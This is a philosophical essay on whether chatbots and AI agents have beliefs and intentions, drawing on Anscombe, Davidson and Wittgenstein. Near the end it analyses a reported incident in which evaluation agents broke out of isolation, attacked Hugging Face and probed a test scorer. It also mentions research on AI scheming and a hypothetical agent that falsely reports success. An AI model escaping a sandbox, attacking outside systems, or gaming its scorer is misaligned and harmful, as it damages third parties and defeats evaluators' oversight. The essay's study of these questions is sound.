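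Shanahan has long described chatbots as playing roles, and he counts the helpful assistant as one of them. An actor who plays Ptolemy does not believe that the earth stands still, but the comparison is imperfect, because an actor has her own views offstage and there may be nothing comparable behind a chatbot's roles. In a 2023 paper on role play, Shanahan and two colleagues discuss a game in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the user asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different one that also fits its earlier answers. The persona claimed to have an object in mind, but no particular object had been settled. A persona can have definite beliefs only about what its instructions, its training and the conversation so far have settled.

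*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) nevertheless argues that the character has a mind and the network is only the engine that simulates it. The character can surprise a user who has misjudged it and so correct his expectations, which a character in a finished novel cannot do for its reader. An interpretationist can accept much of this, but she should hesitate when a novelist asks a chatbot to voice a murderer. The murderer's supposed intentions predict the next line of dialogue, but not that the system will harm anyone if it gets the chance.

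The assistant may also be more than just one of many roles, since developers train the network to return to it by default. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give it a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated conversations, and that researchers can find directions in its internal activity that go with particular traits. They therefore propose two further candidates, a persona within one conversation and a persona across all of a network's conversations. Nora's chatbot contradicted itself about the museum if the subject is the assistant across all conversations, but if each thread has its own subject, two subjects disagreed. Beckmann and Butlin accept that no one answer may be clearly correct, but a scorekeeper still has to decide which candidate she is dealing with to know whether to complain.

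### Ascribing to a part what belongs to the whole

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and Peter Hacker warned against a related mistake. They hold that only the whole human being believes, decides or remembers. Scientists often write that the brain does these things, a mistake Bennett and Hacker call the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part". Their argument rests on Wittgenstein's remark about living human beings and what behaves like them. It is the child, not her brain, who looks for her ball under the sofa and says where she left it.

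By the same reasoning, a network that returns probabilities for the next token is only a part of a chatbot, and it is a mistake to say that the network believes anything. Research on networks is still useful. Chalmers says that a neural network would encode lasting attitudes in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and active ones in its current activity. That may be true even if the attitudes belong to something larger, because something can encode a belief without having it. Similarly, when a probe finds activity that correlates with false statements, this doesn't show that the network disbelieves them. Goldstein and Levinstein draw a compatible distinction, asking about representation mainly in the network and about action mainly in the chatbot built on it.

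Dennett replied to Bennett and Hacker that attributing simpler versions of belief to parts of a brain can help explain how the person thinks. Whoever is right about brains, the whole they belong to is clearly the person. With a chatbot, the whole could be the network and its surrounding program, a robot that carries both, or the conversation thread. The network isn't part of a persona, just as an actor's brain isn't part of Hamlet. So Bennett and Hacker's warning against attributing mental states to parts counts against the network as the subject, but it doesn't show which of the other candidates is the right one. They might well deny that any of them behaves enough like a human being to qualify.

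### Whether people are a fair comparison

People are inconsistent too. In a study published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the programmes were described by how many lives they would save, 72 per cent chose the one that would save 200 for certain. When a different group read the same programmes described by how many people would die, only 22 per cent chose it. We don't conclude from this that people have no preferences about life and death, so it would be unfair to demand perfect consistency of a language model.

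To measure how inconsistent models are, Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions, reversed the order of the possible answers, and asked for a number in place of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the answers of different countries. But this comparison with differences between countries doesn't show how much the same changes would have shifted people's answers. People also answer differently when the rating scale changes or when they have to give reasons. A fair test would give people and models the same questions in the same two formats.

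*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes research in which different models stated nearly identical values, agreeing with one another far more than people do, although their behaviour often diverged from those values. This agreement is weak evidence that the models hold the values they state, because models that learn from similar text can be expected to give similar answers whether or not they do.

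A better comparison would be between how people and chatbots respond once someone points out a conflict. A person who sees both descriptions of the disease side by side can recognise that the programmes are the same, settle on one answer, and give that answer next week. A chatbot may do as well within one conversation, but without notes it can't carry the answer into the next. In this respect it resembles a man with severe amnesia who changes his mind every morning. We would say that his beliefs don't last, and we can say this because he is plainly the same man each day.

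We count a person's contradictions against her because we already know, from her body and her life, that she made both statements. With a chatbot, consistency is part of the evidence about who the subject is, so we have to choose a subject before we can compare it with a person. If we choose a single conversation, we should compare it with someone giving one interview, and a good model may do quite well. If we choose the network, we have no human comparison, because nobody has ever given thousands of interviews at once and played a different part in each whenever the interviewer asked.

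## What intention requires beyond belief

Nora may believe that the museum is open on Tuesday and never go. To explain a visit, we also need to know what she wants and what she has decided to do. The language criterion covers intention as well as belief, but it is less well supported for intention. Wittgenstein and his student Elizabeth Anscombe, who both thought hard about the connection between intention and language, allowed that a cat can intend to catch a bird.

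### Purposes, actions and plans

A spider spins a web to catch flies. A spider that has never met a fly spins one too, so the web can have this purpose without the spider having flies in mind. A man who doodles during a meeting is drawing intentionally, though he may have no purpose. A woman who decides at breakfast to visit a museum on Tuesday intends to do something she hasn't begun. Even if she falls ill and never goes, she did intend to.

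Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguishes between expressing an intention for the future, calling an action intentional, and asking with what intention someone acted. She accepts "for no particular reason" as an answer when we ask why someone is doing something. But she thinks that if nobody ever gave any other answer, there would be no such thing as intentional action. On her view, someone who doodles for no particular reason acts intentionally because he belongs among creatures that often do things for reasons.

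Davidson at first thought that there were intentional actions but no such state as intending. He later called this an error, because people form intentions long before they act and sometimes never act on them.

Anscombe distinguishes expressing an intention from making a prediction by how the speaker would justify each. In an example of Wittgenstein's, a man says that he is going to take two powders and that half an hour later he will be sick. Both statements are about the future, and either may turn out false, but he didn't learn that he was going to take the powders by observing his own behaviour. If asked to justify what he said, he would give evidence that he will be sick, such as what happened last time, but for the powders he would give a reason for taking them, perhaps that his doctor told him to.

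### Cats, chess and saying what one will do

Wittgenstein looked for an inner experience of intending, but it seemed to vanish when he tried to remember it precisely. He then asked what the natural expression of an intention is, and answered: "Look at a cat when it stalks a bird" (§647). The cat freezes when the bird looks up and creeps forward when it goes back to feeding. We can see what the cat is trying to do without knowing of any accompanying inner experience.

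Other intentions depend on customs and institutions. Wittgenstein's example in §337 is chess, which nobody could intend to play if the game did not exist. A Roman who slid a carved horse across a chequered floor was not intending to play chess, whatever he was thinking. The cat can intend to catch the bird in front of it without any institution, but nothing it does would show that it intends to catch one on Thursday.

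Anscombe agrees that the cat has an intention, but thinks Wittgenstein was wrong to say that it expresses one. She says we might as well call a car's stalling the expression of its being about to stop. She thinks expressing an intention is a matter of convention, like giving an order. The cat's crouch is part of the hunt, not a conventional sign of it. Gustafsson (2012), in *Anscombe on Animal Intention*, says that animals manifest their intentions, while language users express theirs.

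Stuart Hampshire, in *Thought and Action* (1959), was stricter. He held that it is senseless to attribute intentions to an animal that cannot reflect on what it is going to do and announce it to itself or others. In his view, such an animal lacks intentions, not just the means to tell us about them.

This is plausible for the woman at breakfast, since nothing she is doing yet shows where she will be on Tuesday, but it is less plausible for the cat. If a man crept towards a bird with a net, we would say what he intended to do without waiting for him to tell us. Hampshire could reply that we assume the man could tell us if we asked. But we can tell that he is after the bird from the way he moves and the net in his hand, and we can tell as much from the cat's movements.

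Anscombe's followers disagree about what makes one attribution of intention to an animal better than another. *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* takes its title from her answer to someone who asks why a cat is slinking along. According to the article, Moran and Stone put so much weight on language that any attribution to an animal begins to look arbitrary. Gustafsson looks to biology, particularly to what helps members of a species flourish. The article itself proposes that we can sometimes simply see what an animal intends.

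People also see intentions where there are none. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and all but one described the shapes as living things engaged in actions such as chasing or fighting. The shapes would have moved in the same way whatever happened around them, but a cat changes its path when the bird hops behind a bush. We can therefore check an apparent intention by seeing whether the behaviour adjusts to circumstances. We can check a machine in the same way, whereas Gustafsson's appeal to biology doesn't help there, because a machine belongs to no species.

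### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, when it asks for the person's reason for acting. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the question does not apply if someone was unaware of what he was doing, or knew it only because he had noticed it. So it does not apply to a man who is asked why he is tapping his foot and says "Was I?" People normally know what they are doing intentionally without having to look. The woman who alerted the prowler knew in this way that she was turning on the light, but not that she was alerting anyone.

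Anscombe illustrates what is special about this knowledge with a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose the shopper's list says "butter" but he comes out with margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he can correct it by going back to the shop. If the detective's list says "butter", the mistake is in the list, and the detective can correct it with a pencil. Knowing what one is doing intentionally resembles having the shopper's list, since the action has to match the knowledge.

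Davidson doubted that doing something intentionally requires knowing that one is doing it. In "Intending" (1978), he describes someone pressing hard as he writes in order to make ten legible carbon copies, with no confidence that he is succeeding. If the tenth copy is legible, he made it intentionally, though he didn't know he was making it. Anscombe's defenders can answer that he made the copies by writing, and that he at least knew he was writing.

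Even this weaker requirement is hard to apply to the cat. Anscombe accepts that a cat cannot express knowledge of its own actions, but she still thinks we can ask why it is slinking along. She seems to be describing how people act intentionally rather than laying down a condition that every creature must meet.

### Reasons that justify and cause

Davidson explained flipping a light switch by a belief and a desire, and called such a pair a primary reason. In Lepore and Ludwig's example in *Davidson*, a man buys flowers because it is his wedding anniversary. His wish to please his wife and his belief that flowers will please her show what could be said for buying them from his point of view, at least in one respect.

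A man's beliefs and desires don't by themselves show why he bought flowers. Suppose he believes that buying them will please both the person he is giving them to and the florist, whom he secretly loves. He then has two reasons, and either would justify the purchase in his eyes, but he may have acted on only one. Davidson argues that the reason he acted on is the one that caused him to act. Before Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons and Causes", most philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein denied that reasons were causes.

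Davidson came to see that causing the action is not enough either. In his example, he intends to meet his daughter at a restaurant on her birthday. He thinks her birthday is tomorrow, so he goes to the restaurant today to book a table. Her birthday is actually today, and she happens to be there. His intention causes him to meet her there on her birthday, but he does so by luck, not intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly how an intention must cause an action to rule out such cases.

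An intention is more than a belief and a desire. Nora may want to spend Tuesday afternoon in the museum and also want to spend it by the sea, but if she is thinking clearly she can't intend to do both. Lepore and Ludwig report that in Davidson's later work, a desire counts in favour of an action only in some respect, while an intention is an unconditional judgement in favour of the action that commits the person to act.

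This account of action doesn't mention language. Davidson denies intentions to animals because intentions require beliefs and he thinks beliefs require language. So if his arguments about the dog's beliefs fail, he has no separate argument that it can't intend to catch the cat.

### Whether a chess computer wants to win

Dennett treats a chess computer as an opponent that wants to win, but Davidson regards such talk as metaphorical. He argues that to play chess, a player must want to win or at least understand what winning is. That requires a general idea of winning that applies to other activities too, as well as some idea of a rule and of doing something for its own sake. A player's desire to win also has to compete with other things she values, and it may fade if she keeps losing. A computer that can only choose chess moves has no competing desires.

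A follower of Dennett can reply that the computer wants to win in a simple way, as a mosquito may want blood without weighing it against anything else. Davidson's argument explains why the computer does not want to win as a grandmaster does, but it is less clear that a desire must be as complicated as a grandmaster's to count as a desire.

A good language model has much of what the chess computer lacked. It can explain what winning means in chess, at auctions and in court, and why someone might let a child win. An agent built on such a model may also give up an approach after several failures, or choose a slower one because its user has forbidden the faster one.

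Davidson's demand for competing desires is harder to assess. Zhou and Ackerman's models ranked outcomes consistently, but their work was no better when a highly ranked outcome was at stake. If a person's ranking affected her efforts so little, she might still have preferences, but we would doubt that she wanted any of the outcomes very much.

### Intention as a practical commitment

On Brandom's view, Nora's claim that the museum is open commits her to its being true that the museum is open, whereas her intention to go there on Tuesday commits her to making it true that she goes. He uses "I shall" to express practical commitments of this second kind. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), his example is someone who reasons that only opening her umbrella will keep her dry, and concludes "I shall open my umbrella". When she then opens it, she is responding to a commitment she has acknowledged.

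Suppose a woman reasons that only opening her umbrella will keep her dry, so she shall open it. Davidson thinks her reason is incomplete until we add that she wants to stay dry. Brandom thinks the inference is already good, and that attributing the wish to her means saying that she treats reasoning of this kind as good. He applies the same idea to a bank employee who reasons that he is going to work, so he shall wear a tie. The employee treats his position at the bank as a reason to wear a tie, and may have no wish that wearing it would satisfy.

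Other people can adopt a speaker's claims on her authority, but not her practical commitments. If Nora says that the museum is open, Sam can repeat this, but if she says that she shall spend Tuesday there, he isn't thereby entitled to conclude that he shall too.

Talk of commitment is less natural where nobody else is involved. A man who privately decides to give up sugar and then changes his mind owes no one an explanation, though he would if he had promised his doctor. Brandom can answer that the intention binds the man for as long as he has it, so he goes wrong if he plans to have sugar in his coffee before he has changed his mind. That is plausible, but the requirement seems to be one of consistency, which does not obviously need a second person to enforce it.

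### Whether meaning or intention comes first

Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window and mistakes it for a bat, the flying animal. Everyone else can see what it is, so if she says "A bat is stuck in the window", they will naturally think that she means the equipment. But in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that what she has said is false, because her intention to refer to the animal settles what "bat" means.

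They extend the argument to unambiguous words. The same marks and sounds could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker's attitudes have to determine which language she is using. They think that language models have no suitable attitudes and that readers therefore supply whatever meaning the outputs seem to have.

If we combine this argument with the language criterion, we get a circle. Sita can mean something by her words only if she has certain intentions, and she can have intentions only if she means something by her words. It then seems nobody could have started to do either.

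Hattiangadi and Schoubye can avoid the circle because the intentions they have in mind may be implicit. Implicit intentions involve no concepts and have no propositional content. A person shows them in what she does, even if she could never put them into words, so a creature might have them before it had a language. But if these states are intentions, the language criterion is false of at least some intentions. If they are not, because intentions must have propositional content, the criterion may still be true, but meaning would then require less than intention.

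They deny that language models have even implicit intentions, partly because a model converts "bat" into the same string of numbers whether the word means the animal or the equipment. This is true only of the first step. The network then changes those numbers based on the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. They also point out that the same kind of network can learn to process amino acid sequences. That shows that a language model's network could have learned something else, but it doesn't show what the network did learn.

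A follower of Davidson would accept that meaning and intention depend on each other but deny that either has to come first. On this view, we work out what a speaker intends and what their words mean together, so we can't first establish that a model has no intentions and then infer that its words are meaningless.

Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a model gets names from people who already use them, much as the girl in class got the name "Plato". They think the intention needed to refer with a name may be very slight. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from Kripke. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark also got the name from other people, but he is not using it to talk about the emperor. To do that, he would have to intend to use the name as they do.

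The intentions might also belong to the people who designed the system. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", nobody at the bank has either of them in mind, but the name still refers to one of them because of the bank's general intentions and the form that this customer filled in. On this view, language models similarly have the purpose of giving true and relevant answers. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model replies that a bat can, this purpose gives us a reason to say that "bat" refers to the animal. The reason is weaker if the user has asked for the first line of a story and the model produces "A bat was stuck in the window".

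This reply avoids the circle, because the designers could already speak. But it does not make the model a language user. A station departure board displays true sentences, but it has no intentions of its own, and the railway's intentions do not make it a language user either. The same article describes a Labrador called Zoe, who stands by her dish to remind her owner that it is suppertime. Unlike the board, Zoe acts intentionally, although she has no language.

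### An agent with a list

Suppose Nora asks a software agent to buy her a museum ticket for Tuesday. It writes a list of steps, finds that the morning is sold out, and chooses the afternoon. Like the cat, it changes course when something gets in its way, which is some reason to say that it is trying to get her a ticket.

Now suppose the agent books Wednesday instead of Tuesday by mistake. If it notices that the booking doesn't match its list and corrects the booking, it is using the list as the shopper does. If it changes the list to say "Wednesday" and reports success, it is using the list as the detective does. An agent may have to read its list to find out what it is doing, but this alone doesn't count against its having an intention, because the shopper reads his list too.

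Anscombe also gives a condition for saying that someone does one thing in order to bring about another. The person must accept that he can't have that intention if he agrees that the first thing will not lead to the second. We can test the agent for this by telling it, truthfully, that the page it is filling in sells only gift vouchers. If it was filling in the page to get a ticket, it should stop and look elsewhere. If it carries on, it may only be completing a familiar kind of form.

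The list might also include checking the opening hours again on Monday evening. The agent may not be running at all until then, but a sleeping person can still intend to make a telephone call in the morning. Whether the agent takes account of the plan in the meantime matters more. If Nora asks it on Sunday to shut down her account for two days, an agent that still intended to check the hours on Monday would point out that the shutdown would prevent the check.

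### What moved the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

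Not every motive is an intention. Anscombe points out that a man may kill out of revenge, which concerns something his victim did, or act out of friendship, which puts his action in a certain light. METR's claim is about what the agents were trying to achieve, so it is about their intentions.

An agent's written reasoning is some evidence for such a claim. But Wittgenstein notes in §641 that even a man who says to himself "Now I'll deceive him" may not mean it quite seriously, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its actions. What the agents looked for is better evidence. An agent that wanted only the answers would have no reason to keep looking once it had them, but one that wanted to understand the scorer might still read the scoring program.

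The two motives may also have served the same further aim. Anscombe imagines a man who moves his arm up and down, and so works a pump, and so supplies a house with poisoned water, and so poisons the people inside. Each description explains why he is doing what the previous one describes. Similarly, the agents might have wanted to understand the scorer in order to get a higher score. METR's answer would then be correct, but we could ask "Why?" again.

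Wittgenstein's remark about the cat allows us to see an intention in what the agents did. But wanting to understand a scorer depends on the practice of setting and marking tests, just as wanting to play chess depends on the practice of chess, and his stricter followers would deny that the agents take part in any such practice. Anscombe could ask why the agents broke in, as she asks why the cat slinks. If they answered, she would want to know whether their answer guided what they did, like the shopper's list, or only recorded it, like the detective's.

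Hampshire's reason for denying intentions to cats does not obviously apply to agents that can write down what they are going to do, though he would have to ask whether they meant anything by it. Davidson would require that wanting to understand the scorer both made the attack worth making in the agents' eyes and caused them to make it. He would also require that the agents had enough of a history with things like files and scorers to have beliefs about them. For Brandom, an agent that wrote "I shall find out how the scorer works" intended to do so only if the other agents could hold it to what it wrote. If they asked for an explanation when an agent failed to do what it had said, that would be some evidence that they could.

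An interpretationist would accept METR's claim if it predicted the agents' behavior better than competing explanations did. She would also have to decide whether the motive belonged to each agent or to the group.

Researchers have attributed too much on evidence of this sort before. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

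Washoe, a chimpanzee, famously made the signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have seen some water and then a bird. Herbert Terrace, who had taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed video recordings and reported in 1979 that Nim often copied signs his teacher had just made. This was a good reason to doubt that Nim had learned a language, but not that he wanted the banana he was signing for. Similarly, someone who thinks the agents' messages meant nothing can still ask what the agents were trying to do.

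METR's evidence is better than an anecdote about a swan because it comes from many agents and nobody staged the attack to see whether they would scheme. But METR explained a single episode after it happened. Researchers could test the explanation by repeating the evaluation inside a closed simulation, giving some agents the scoring program and others only the answers. If METR is right, agents with the scoring program should mostly leave the simulated company alone, while those with only the answers should still try to break in.
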